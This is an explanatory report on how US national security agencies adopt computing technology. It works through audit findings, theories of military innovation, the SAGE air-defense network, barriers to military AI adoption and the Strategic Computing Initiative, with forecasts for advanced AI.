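# How national security agencies adopt new computing, and what that predicts for advanced AI

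## What does it mean for a defense or intelligence agency to adopt a computing technology?

Defense and intelligence agencies have used computing machinery since the 1930s, when American military codebreakers began sorting intercepted messages on commercial punched-card machines. During the Second World War, the U.S. Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to calculate artillery firing tables. Computers are now used in nearly every part of military and intelligence work. Some systems reached their users within months, while others were funded for years and never came into regular use. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest of these technologies, and the record of earlier ones is the main evidence on how agencies will adopt it and what safety checks they will apply.

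Most of that record concerns the United States, where the central body is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon). It has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Some recent documents use only the new name.

### From invention to diffusion

Saying that an army "has" a new program can mean several different things. Suppose a university laboratory writes software that predicts which truck engines will soon fail (invention). An Army office then buys 5,000 licences (purchase), and technicians install the software in forty maintenance garages (fielding). The software needs repair records in a format that the garages do not keep, so the mechanics would have to enter every record twice. They keep using their old spreadsheet, and nobody opens the new program. The project is a success on paper because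 the contractor has delivered and the Army has paid, but the Army has not adopted the software. Adoption means regular use of a technology by its intended units. If the mechanics in six garages ran the program every morning and used it to order parts, those six garages would have adopted it. Diffusion is the wider spread of a technology through a whole organisation, or from one state to others.

Cases of agencies buying equipment and not using it are easy to find in reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes an Army program that produced nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets across its first two versions. These headsets did not meet soldiers' needs, and the Army is sending them to storage. Equipment can also fail after it reaches the troops. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion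 in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on his service as an Army aviation officer to describe how the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones in 2014. The drones were slow to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle, and some units left them behind when they deployed to combat.

Greenwalt (2025), in *Developing a Model of National Security Innovation*, argues that innovation begins with an "operational" prototype, one that users can operate and, if necessary, take into battle. He thinks most earlier prototypes only add to knowledge. He also counts new ways of using equipment as innovation, citing France, which had more tanks than Germany at the start of the Second World War but worse ideas about how to use them.

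Officials more often count transition, the handover of a technology from a research program to a user who pays for and runs it. The term has no stable official meaning. According to a senior official quoted in GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), people had generally taken it to mean integration into an acquisition program. In August 2022 three under secretaries widened it to include fielding a new capability and transferring technology to industry or another government agency. For its own prototyping programs, the Pentagon's research and engineering office counts a transition when a prototype passes to a program of record, a system with its own continuing line in the defense budget. By that rule, 42 of 50 projects, or 84 percent, transitioned in fiscal year 2023. The unused engine software would also count, provided the Army had given it a budget line. The 84 percent figure is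 evidence that the services accepted the prototypes, but it doesn't show whether any soldier uses them.

### Who can hold a technology back

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities for high-risk research, usually in programs of three to five years. It does not equip troops. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) concluded that DARPA treated the transition of technology to users as a secondary priority, so a program could meet its technical goals and end with nobody ready to take it over. In the ten programs GAO examined in detail, the factors that mattered most to a successful transition were military or commercial demand and a link to a field in which DARPA had a sustained interest.

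The armed services draft their own budgets, run most contracts and train the troops, so they have several ways to slow a project they did not ask for. In 2023 the Pentagon's leadership started Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, using money already in the services' budgets. The services required the Replicator team to use existing contract arrangements, according to Steckler, and by the August 2025 deadline the initiative had delivered only hundreds of drones.

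The Secretary's office stands above the services and can issue orders and policy, but its research and engineering branch has no legal power to certify that the services' budgets match department-wide priorities. Army officials told GAO that they at first thought the funding for one of the branch's experimentation programs was "free money" on top of their own. In fiscal year 2024 they learned that cuts elsewhere in their research budget would offset it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) warned that delegation to lower levels under current reforms could reduce the authority and oversight of the Secretary's office.

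Some intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, belong to the Defense Department, but the Central Intelligence Agency does not. Both kinds buy technology under classified budgets and control the classified data and networks that an analytical tool needs, so they can prevent a tool from being used by refusing it access.

Congress controls federal spending, a power the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) traces to Article I of the Constitution. Congress can deny funding to a new system or keep an old one in service. For more than a decade, the Air Force has tried to retire its Global Hawk drone and spend the money on a successor better suited to electronic warfare, but the appropriations committees have repeatedly blocked it. Contractors lobby in these funding disputes to protect their existing products. They can also decline to sell. In 2018, after thousands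 of its employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a military AI program.

### The ordinary route from research to use

In the United States, adoption normally begins with a requirement, a written statement of what a force needs. Until 2025, joint requirements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which was notoriously slow. A memo of 20 August ended it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). The defense act for fiscal year 2026 creates a faster replacement, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary*. Steckler sees a drawback in the change, because the old process, despite its delays, clarified what companies should build and what officials should buy.

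A requirement needs a budget line. A service or laboratory proposes the project in a planning document, senior officials review it, the President submits a budget, and Congress appropriates the money. According to GAO, the wait from proposal to funding can be almost two years. Congress also appropriates research and procurement money separately, so a project that has used up its research money cannot simply start spending procurement money.

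The next step is the contract. Since March 2025, the U.S. Department of War has preferred a special route for software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, according to its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes two phases. The program office first writes strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support, and then developers deliver working software in short, repeated cycles. Buyers who cannot judge the product may choose the wrong supplier. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), many interviewees from the industry said that some contracts go to the firm with the best marketing. Their views may be biased, since they are sellers and some may have lost bids.

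Before anyone can use the software, officials must accredit it by granting an "authority to operate", which is formal permission to run it on a government network. They base this decision mainly on information security. Testers also have to collect evidence that the system works, which can take longer than building it. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, flew a year after the 2012 contract, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019.

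Training and doctrine, the military's written guidance on how to fight, come last. Replicator supplied drones without any new doctrine. A defense official told Steckler that in 2024, during fighting with the Houthi movement in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

Programs usually stall at one of two points. The better known is the "valley of death" between research and procurement. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported GAO's explanation that buyers may want a more mature technology than research organisations are willing to develop. Starting procurement early does not remove the problem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programs that entered a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. The second point comes after delivery, when units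 have the equipment but lack the time, training or reason to use it. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, in which the speed of adoption depends on money and the ability to reorganise, applies most directly to this second point.

Major weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. That average includes ships and missiles, and software doesn't have to take as long, but it can. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled new control software for the GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion in spending. By contrast, the small manufacturer of LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The contract came through a program that pays for finished products until the regular budget can fund them.

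### Four questions of safety review

A safety review is a check, before or during use, that can delay, limit or stop a system because of the harm it might do. Offices use the term for different reviews, in which they ask different questions.

| Question | Who usually asks it | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system secure? | The official who accredits software for a network | Evidence about access, data flows and known vulnerabilities |
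| Does it work in realistic conditions? | Operational testers | Trials under combat conditions with typical users |
| Can it cause an accident? | Safety engineers and certification boards | An analysis of hazards, their likelihood and severity, and the measures against them |
| Is its use lawful and authorised? | Military lawyers, policy officials and commanders | Legal review, rules of engagement and approval for the particular use |

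An agency might consider a program that finds armoured vehicles in drone video and passes their positions to a weapon. An accrediting official may establish that no outsider can reach the program's data, but it may still mistake a bus for a troop carrier in the rain. Operational testers could discover that error, but they are much less likely to discover a rare fault that sends the weapon towards friendly troops. After forty test flights without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 7 in 100, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Finding such a fault requires an analysis of how the parts can fail together. Even a program without faults can be used in an unlawful attack, because the law of armed conflict also concerns who else is near the target and what the commander knows. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons therefore requires that they allow "appropriate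 levels of human judgment over the use of force", and an accuracy score cannot show whether they do.

The answers also go out of date. Replicator's main drone, the Switchblade, had undergone only limited initial testing and performed poorly against electronic warfare in Ukraine. The Fire Scout had undergone six years of operational and safety assessments when a series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months.

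### What "advanced AI" means in December 2026

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the term covers too many military systems, from logistics software to drone swarms, for a criticism of one to hold for the others, and recommends dropping it wherever possible. This report uses "advanced AI" more narrowly, to mean frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time) and the agents that run on them. An agent is a model with tools, memory and a goal, which takes a series of steps without separate instructions for each. Earlier military systems mostly did one job, such as recognising objects in images, whereas the same frontier model can summarise reports, write code and answer a planner's questions.

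Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build and own advanced AI models and sell access to them, mostly to civilian customers. The product exists before any military requirement does, so an agency can skip much of the research stage. But the agency then depends on a supplier that has its own views about how the models should be used. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had an open dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

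General-purpose models are also harder to review than ordinary software. Their behaviour depends on training data and can shift with a new version or a new environment, and nobody can test every input. Lugo and Davis traced a hypothetical AI program through the planning phase of the software pathway and found that the pathway's guidance on training data, retraining and declining performance was weak or missing. Some guidance on these topics appears in supplementary documents, but each program office has to find and interpret them.

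Employees can even start using a technology before their agency buys it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports a survey in which public employees' individual use of AI exceeded adoption by their organisations in every region. Only 32 percent of American respondents said their organisation had adopted it. The survey was not about defense, and classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet, leave employees less room to use tools on their own initiative.

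### Limits of the evidence

Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about adoption. Wood and colleagues admit that an account of some military AI systems requires "educated guesswork", and intelligence agencies publish even less about their tools than the armed services do. Few other states release records as detailed as the American ones, so patterns in the open literature may be specific to American institutions.

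Much of the public information comes from the organisations being judged. When GAO reviewed DARPA in 2015, it could not reliably report how many of 150 completed programs had led to a transition, because DARPA defined and tracked outcomes inconsistently. Inside the services, careers can depend on reporting good news. Steckler's own squadron won an award as the Army's best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the Shadow drones. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the program.

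Audits and journalism, by contrast, favor failures. GAO reported on the headsets and the GPS software for a House subcommittee that had asked about waste, and it chose its cases accordingly. Committees have no reason to hold hearings on maintenance software that mechanics use every day without trouble. Failures are therefore probably more common among well-documented cases than among all military computing projects, although agencies can classify their failures too, and nobody can calculate the difference from open records.

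## What makes a military take up a new technology, or refuse it?

States with access to the same technology have often used it very differently. In the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move large forces quickly. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first valued its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses both cases to distinguish a new technology from a military innovation, by which he means a significant change in how a force organises itself and fights.

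Scholars have argued since the 1980s about what makes militaries change. An article in Small Wars Journal describes four main schools of thought, beginning with the political scientist Barry Posen. They explain change by relations between civilians and officers, rivalry between the services, struggles within one service, or culture. Ministers or generals started most of the changes these schools study, and researchers know much less about changes that start with units in the field. This is a serious gap for computing, because soldiers can write software themselves, even though they can't build large equipment such as battleships.

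### Civilians, senior officers and culture

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He assumed that large organizations prefer stability and that officers keep to the methods they know, since peace gives them little evidence that those methods have stopped working. He argued that change comes when a foreign threat grows and civilian leaders start to look closely at military plans. The civilians lack technical knowledge, so they rely on dissenting officers, or "mavericks", for it. British air defense fits this account well. The Royal Air Force favored bombers, but in the late 1930s ministers made it prioritize fighters, which held off the German air force in 1940 with the help of radar. The account fits the U.S. Marine Corps badly, because Marine officers worked out how to land troops on defended beaches in the 1920s and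 1930s, when few civilians took an interest and no attack was near.

Stephen Rosen used the Marines as evidence for a different theory in *Winning the Next War* (1991). In peacetime, he argued, change depends on senior officers whom their colleagues already respect. These officers form a new idea of how the next war will be fought and create a route to promotion for younger officers who practise it. Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, did this for American naval aviation in the 1920s. A 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators, so a young officer could choose to fly and still hope to become an admiral. The process takes about a generation. Long-range missiles are a difficult case for Rosen's theory because they arrived much faster. In 1954 a civilian official and a committee of scientists persuaded the U.S. Air Force to set up a special organisation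 for them, and the first were ready in 1959, when bomber officers still held most of the Air Force's top posts.

Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) argues that strategic culture, meaning a society's habits of thought about war, shaped how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded to precision weapons and computerised command. Soviet officers described the coming revolution in warfare in the late 1970s but lacked the electronics to carry it out. The United States built the weapons in the 1970s but produced a theory of them only in the 1990s, partly by reading the Soviet work. Israel used such weapons in combat in 1982 and theorised about them later still. In Adamsky's account, the Soviets theorised early because their style of reasoning favoured broad theory, while the Americans did so late because theirs favoured solving separate technical problems.

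Cultures change slowly, so this theory does not easily explain rapid reversals. In Ukraine, senior leaders at first resisted small drones flown by video link, and later drones guided by fibre-optic cable, because both seemed low-tech. According to an analyst Steckler interviewed, demand from the front overrode them. Horowitz points out that cultural explanations also risk being circular, because it is hard to tell whether an organisation is open to a technology until it has tried to adopt it.

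### Users and the wider economy

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former naval officer, studied the people who use military software. One case in his *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) is FalconView, a mapping program for planning flights. The U.S. Air Force's official planning system was expensive and awkward. In the 1990s, reserve pilots and a university laboratory in Georgia wrote a simpler program for ordinary personal computers, and it spread through the services because pilots liked it. Lindsay argues that war keeps changing the problem software has to solve, and that users notice first. They repair and extend their tools, often against the rules.

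If every unit modifies its own tools, however, the units may be unable to exchange data, and it may be unclear which version has a fault. Lindsay therefore thought improvisation works best when a central office supports it and keeps the results compatible. His theory is less useful for technologies that users cannot make themselves. A squadron can write a mapping program or instructions for a language model, but it cannot train a frontier model.

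Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity most benefit the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. This takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers. German scientists led in several fields in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more from the period's machinery because its colleges and firms trained more people to apply it. An army draws on the same engineers and suppliers, so on this view a country with the best laboratories can still fall behind in the military use of a new technology.

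Nuclear weapons are an exception, since a small, secret program can produce a decisive weapon without the technology spreading through the economy. Ukraine is a more recent problem for the theory. It deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler, but relies heavily on cheap Chinese parts. A state at war can apparently make up for some of the industrial base it lacks by importing parts, at least while the supplier keeps selling.

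### Adoption capacity

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz 2010) argues that how an innovation spreads depends largely on two things it requires of the organisation that adopts it.

Financial intensity is the amount of money and other resources a force must mobilise to adopt an innovation. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit, and is lower when civilian industry already makes the technology. Organisational capital is a force's ability to change how its people work, which shows in its doctrine, education and training. A force succeeds in adopting an innovation if it has both the resources and the organisational capital required, and extra money does not make up for a shortage of organisational capital.

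Organisational capital is difficult to measure, and Horowitz uses three indicators. YRIS's *Book Review*, from a student journal at Yale, describes how he codes them for states:

- Critical task focus is how narrowly a force defines its job, judged from its internal documents. A navy that exists "to control the sea" can accept a new kind of ship more easily than one that exists to fight with battleships.
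- Experimentation is the effort a force puts into testing new methods, judged from its budget.
- Organisational age is the time since the last change of regime or defeat in a major war. Older organisations have more people who can block a decision and more careers that depend on existing methods.

Horowitz estimates how much organisational capital an innovation requires by looking at the first force that used it successfully. The theory gives a different prediction for each combination of the two variables.

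| Money required | Organisational change required | Predicted outcome | Horowitz's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Few states adopt, and the first keeps its lead for a long time | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich states adopt and increase their advantage | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Newer, more flexible organisations adopt, and established ones often fail | Suicide bombing |
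| Low | Low | Adoption is fast and wide, and the first user's lead is short | None among his main cases |

His remaining case, the big-gun battleship of the early twentieth century, falls in the middle on both variables. The battleship made older fleets obsolete, which helped Germany because it had fewer old ships to replace than Britain did. States that cannot adopt an innovation may respond in other ways. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports Horowitz's finding that most countries prefer to counter aircraft carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

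The reviewer in YRIS thinks organisational capital is so loosely defined that an analyst could conclude a state had it just because the state succeeded. Horowitz was aware of this danger, and in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* he requires the analyst to measure capacity before the innovation appears. The reviewer's other objection is harder to answer. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite its poverty, and South Korea abandoned its nuclear program after receiving American protection. In both cases, how much the state wanted the weapon seems to have mattered more than whether it could pay for it.

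### The dispute over suicide bombing

The only large statistical test of the theory concerns terrorist groups. Horowitz chose suicide bombing because it separates his two variables. Almost any group can afford the materials for a bomb, which cost about $150 by one widely cited estimate. But a group has to recruit people who will certainly die and train them in a new way, and it may lose experienced members. Horowitz predicted that younger groups would adopt the method more often than older ones with settled routines. The record seemed to fit this prediction. Hezbollah began its campaign soon after it was founded, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both much older, never used their own members in this way. In data on 233 groups, 41 of which had adopted suicide bombing, he found that younger groups were more likely to have adopted it.

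In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli (2014) reanalysed the case and concluded that it does not support the theory. They first object to how Horowitz calculated a group's age, which was to subtract its founding year from 2006 whether or not the group still existed. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore counted as 23 years old, and one that existed only in 2005 counted as one year old, although neither had time to develop a bureaucracy. Also, 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These groups may have chosen suicide bombing because it had become famous, rather than because they were flexible.

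The study also used group size as a measure of rigidity, because much of the business research behind the theory concerns large firms. The theory predicted that larger groups would adopt less often, but size had either no significant effect or the opposite one.

Gilli and Gilli's most important objection is that Horowitz assumed all the groups had a similar interest in suicide bombing. A group that never tried it might have been unable to organise it, but might also have had easier ways to reach its targets. To estimate each group's incentive, they counted the enemy army's armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. Groups that faced more mechanised armies were more likely to use suicide attacks. Once they included this measure, the effect of organisational age was no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level in seven of nine models. Attacks on military and police targets made up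 64.5 percent of the total, which fits the idea that groups used suicide bombing where ordinary attacks would fail.

Horowitz replied in January 2015 that the right test of his theory was whether a group formed before or after suicide bombing first appeared, not size. He also objected that armoured vehicles have little to do with the defenses of a police station or a bus, and that the data on them stop in 2001, before the worst decade of suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli, in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, accepted that their measure was imperfect but replied that such errors would normally weaken a statistical link rather than create one. They also pointed out that his new tests still could not distinguish flexible groups from groups that simply formed in the age of suicide bombing.

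Gilli and Gilli are more convincing on this case. A weaker form of the theory survives, since they accept that organisations limit the spread of other innovations and reached that conclusion themselves about drones. But anyone who applies the theory has to show that an organisation wanted a technology before concluding that it lacked the capacity to adopt it.

### SAGE: a full case from the 1950s

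The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) was a computer network that the U.S. Air Force built to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent digital reports over telephone lines to a direction centre, where a computer combined them into aircraft tracks. Operators selected suspicious tracks on a screen with a light-sensitive pointer, and the computer calculated a course for a fighter to intercept each aircraft.

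Scientists began the project. After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), persuaded the Air Force's scientific advisers to form a committee on air defense. The committee needed a computer that could react as events happened. MIT was already building one, Whirlwind, which had started as part of a flight simulator for the Navy. The Navy was losing patience with the cost, so the Air Force took over much of the funding. In April 1951, Whirlwind guided a fighter to its target in a test. MIT established Lincoln Laboratory the same year to develop the full system, and IBM built the production computers.

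The first direction centre opened in New Jersey in July 1958, eight and a half years after Valley's committee began work. More than twenty were running by the early 1960s. Estimates of the total cost range from $4 billion to $12 billion in the money of the time, while the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion.

The threat had changed by the time the first SAGE centre opened. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile eleven months earlier, in August 1957, and SAGE could not stop missiles. Most of its centres were above ground and would probably not have survived a missile attack. The Air Force dropped a plan for underground replacements but kept SAGE running against bombers until the early 1980s. The historian Paul Edwards, in *The Closed World* (1996), doubted that it would have worked even against bombers. He wrote that an enemy could easily have jammed SAGE and that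 the Air Force arranged its exercises to hide the system's flaws.

Posen's theory explains the timing of SAGE well, because a new threat led officials to listen to outsiders. It is less accurate about the politics, because civilian leaders did not have to overrule the Air Force. Valley and his colleagues worked through the service's own advisory board, and the Air Force's chief of staff asked MIT to set up the laboratory. Rosen's mechanism played little part, since bomber generals dominated the Air Force and air defense never became the main route to the top. A service can evidently field a very large system without first creating a career for the people who run it. Adamsky could point to an American preference for technical solutions, but that preference would also have been consistent with a cheaper and simpler system.

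Horowitz's financial variable explains why so few countries built anything comparable. His organisational variable is harder to apply because it supports opposite predictions. The Air Force was very young, having become a separate service in 1947, but the US military counts as old because the country had not changed its regime or lost a major war for generations. The organisational change was also smaller than one might expect from the machinery, because fighter pilots kept their role and the main difference was where their directions came from.

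Users, the focus of Lindsay's theory, had little influence on SAGE's original design, although programmers posted to the centers kept adjusting the software. Ding's theory points to SAGE's effects on the civilian economy, which outlasted the defense against bombers. IBM learned to mass-produce a new kind of computer memory and used its experience to build an airline reservation system, and the project trained a large share of the country's early programmers.

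None of the theories treats lateness as a separate problem. The Air Force adopted SAGE by any ordinary definition, since crews used it every day for more than two decades. But the Air Force had spent most of the money on defending against a threat that was no longer the main one.

### What the theory predicts for three uses of AI

Horowitz applied his theory to AI in 2018, when most AI systems were narrow. He expected militaries to adopt image analysis easily, because software that sorts drone video, as in Project Maven, helps analysts with their existing work and threatens no high-status group. He expected far more resistance to systems that help manage battles and to swarms of cheap drones. The same reasoning gives different forecasts for a chat assistant, an AI agent that drafts battle plans, and an autonomous drone.

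| Use | Money required | Organisational change required | Predicted adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant for staff work | Low for each user | Low | Fast and wide, with a short lead for the first user |
| Agent that drafts battle plans | Moderate | High | Quick trials, slow regular use |
| Autonomous drone | Low for one drone, high for a large fleet | Very high | Slow in established forces, faster in new or threatened ones |

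A chat assistant fits into existing jobs. An officer can use it to summarise a long report faster and still send the summary to the same superior. Because the model is a commercial product, equipping each user costs little, but rival states can get similar tools. Being first should therefore bring little lasting advantage.

The agent may run on the same model and cost only somewhat more, mainly because it needs connections to classified data about forces, fuel and terrain. But a battle plan is the work of a whole staff. If the agent produces ten drafts in an hour, officers have to decide who checks them, how many to discard and who answers for a mistake that nobody noticed. According to Horowitz, battle-management systems are likely to require new specialties, and changes in recruiting, training and promotion to produce more people who understand both operations and AI. Staffs may therefore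 install the agent quickly and go on writing the real plan by hand. AI could also enter planning gradually, if officers use an ordinary chat assistant for one part of a plan after another without anyone deciding to change the process. The theory does not cover this, because it treats adoption as a decision by the organisation.

Drones pose a production problem as well as an organisational one. A Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone, according to Steckler, but a large force needs hundreds of thousands of drones, along with batteries, launchers and repair crews. Drones also threaten the standing of pilots. Horowitz describes an Air Force led by fighter pilots as hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft, and cites the U.S. military's decision to stop funding the X-47B, an experimental jet that could land itself on a carrier.

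Ukraine seems to confirm the forecast for drones, since its newly built drone units moved much faster than the American services. But Gilli and Gilli's objection applies here too. Ukraine was fighting for survival and wanted drones far more than the United States did, so its speed may reflect motive as much as flexibility. People still fly most of Ukraine's drones, and the country trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, because autonomous versions do not yet perform as well as human operators. The two variables leave out such technical limits, along with those from law, politics and supply.

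### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorted these obstacles into eight groups in August 2026. He interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defense companies and universities, and drew on his own Army service. He chose autonomous drones as his example because he considers them among the hardest kinds of military AI to adopt. He argues that software alone is easier to build and spread but meets many of the same obstacles.

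| Barrier | An example from Steckler |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | In 2016 the general in charge of Army aviation's training centre warned that more drones would take resources from crewed aircraft |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed the Switchblade drone as an aircraft and another managed its munition |
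| Political obstacles | Lawmakers lobbied for years to keep a troubled class of warship in production to protect jobs |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer put the cost of building drones in the United States at 100 times that of its foreign competitors, because of limits on Chinese parts |
| Testing and evaluation | The THAAD missile defense system began tests in 1995 and reached its first unit in 2008 |
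| Integration | Launch catapults for larger drones in Ukraine break after about twenty uses |
| Oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

Interviews of this kind are good for showing how a project gets stuck, but they cannot show how often each barrier occurs or which one causes the most delay. People who work on drones may also notice obstacles more than smooth cases. The barriers also overlap. A company may see a slow test as a bureaucratic delay, while the tester sees a technical problem.

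Steckler expects a total war with an equal opponent to lower most of the barriers to adoption. Ukraine shortened its approval process for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and one soldier told him that units stop using equipment that fails. A country cannot acquire factories, trained operators and workable doctrine as quickly as it can change its approval process. Steckler wants to keep some of the barriers. He proposes to modernise testing and human control over the use of force, because commanders will not use a system they do not trust. He also criticises the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office.

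His most detailed case, the attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, began with a success. In Iraq in 2006, a task force called ODIN combined drones with Apaches and kept changing its equipment and methods as it learned. The brigade's commander said that up to 95 percent of missions succeeded when the aircraft worked together, compared with 80 percent when they worked alone. These are the commander's own figures, but other officers were also enthusiastic.

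When the Army created permanent mixed units in 2014, it had a more limited aim, which was to replace a scout helicopter it was retiring. It chose the Shadow drone because soldiers knew it and because an Apache pilot could take control of it from the cockpit. The drone was supposed to find targets for the Apaches, but their busy crews had little attention to spare for a second aircraft with an unreliable connection. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the drone for watching the ground, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". The Army spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the pairing before ending it in 2025.

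The Army gave the drone a supporting role in its existing way of fighting, much as the British navy had done with the aircraft carrier. Horowitz would expect this of a force with a narrow idea of its task, but his theory does not explain why the Army continued with the idea for a decade. Steckler's explanation is that officers earned promotion by persisting and reporting success, and junior leaders had no effective way to report that the idea was failing. The incentives that make a military slow to start a new program can also prolong a failing one.

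### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Rosen's remedy would be to give drone specialists their own career path, and the Pentagon is now attempting something similar. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. The project's leaders issued a schedule on 30 November, which Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They were to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and discuss new legal powers with Congress by the end of that month. They plan to name a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027.

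The direction on career fields matters most for Rosen's theory. If he is right, drones will spread through the services once officers who specialise in them can expect to become colonels and generals, and a new headquarters will change little without that prospect. The first useful evidence will come from promotion lists several years from now.

In other respects the plan is closer to Posen's account, because a civilian secretary is forcing the change and has gone outside the usual hierarchy to do it. The project's chief executive, Owen West, is a former Marine and energy trader. Its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who led the development of uncrewed systems. Neither is the kind of established senior officer who protected younger specialists from the rest of the service in Rosen's cases, though the permanent commander might be.

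The services will keep much of the control. Each will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army is also creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command under a memo of 1 October (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). The same services that have favored crewed aircraft may therefore control specialists' promotions. A new combatant command also requires legislation. If Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. A later secretary could withdraw those delegated powers, whereas Moffett's aviators had a law that reserved the carriers for them.

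## What did the Strategic Computing Initiative promise, and what reached its users?

The Pentagon was trying to build autonomous vehicles four decades before it planned an Autonomous Warfare Command. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, on top of its ordinary budget for computer research. It wanted machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and it promised to use them to build a robot scout vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders plan.

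Roland and Shiman (2002) tell the program's history in *Strategic Computing*, using interviews and internal documents. DARPA commissioned the book, argued with the historians over who would control its conclusions, and then withdrew its funding. The historians never got all the records they asked for, and they found better ones in former employees' attics and basements than in the agency's files. The program's veterans enjoyed discussing the technology but avoided criticising one another on the record, so the book has less evidence on their disagreements than on contracts and tests.

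### How the program came about

Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, proposed the program in September 1982. He believed computer chips, computer design and artificial intelligence were ready for large advances, and that progress in each would help the others. He also thought budget cuts in the 1970s had left American universities with more good researchers than they could pay for. His plan would have cost between $648 million and $730 million over six years.

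Two political circumstances made such a sum possible. Ronald Reagan, president since 1981, was increasing military research, and Japan had announced its Fifth Generation program, a government effort to build computers for AI. Kahn warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and many members of Congress found Japanese competition more alarming than the Soviet Union.

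The remaining circumstance was the partnership between Kahn, who knew the research field, and his superior, DARPA director Robert Cooper, who knew how to sell a program to Congress. Posen's theory of military change, in which a foreign threat makes civilian leaders listen to technical outsiders, fits these events fairly well, though the threat was largely commercial and the armed services had not asked for the program.

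### Technology push and demand pull

Kahn drew the program as a pyramid. The bottom layer was infrastructure, such as networks and research computers. Above it came microelectronics, new computer designs, AI software and military applications, in that order. The final version of the pyramid had "a broad base of machine intelligence technology" at the top. Better chips would allow engineers to build parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors. These computers would be fast enough to run programs for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning.

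Kahn favoured technology push, meaning research that goes where the technology leads. He expected better technology to produce useful applications but refused to say which ones or when. He argued that asking for such predictions was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they would find before they set out, since they would not have needed to go if they had known.

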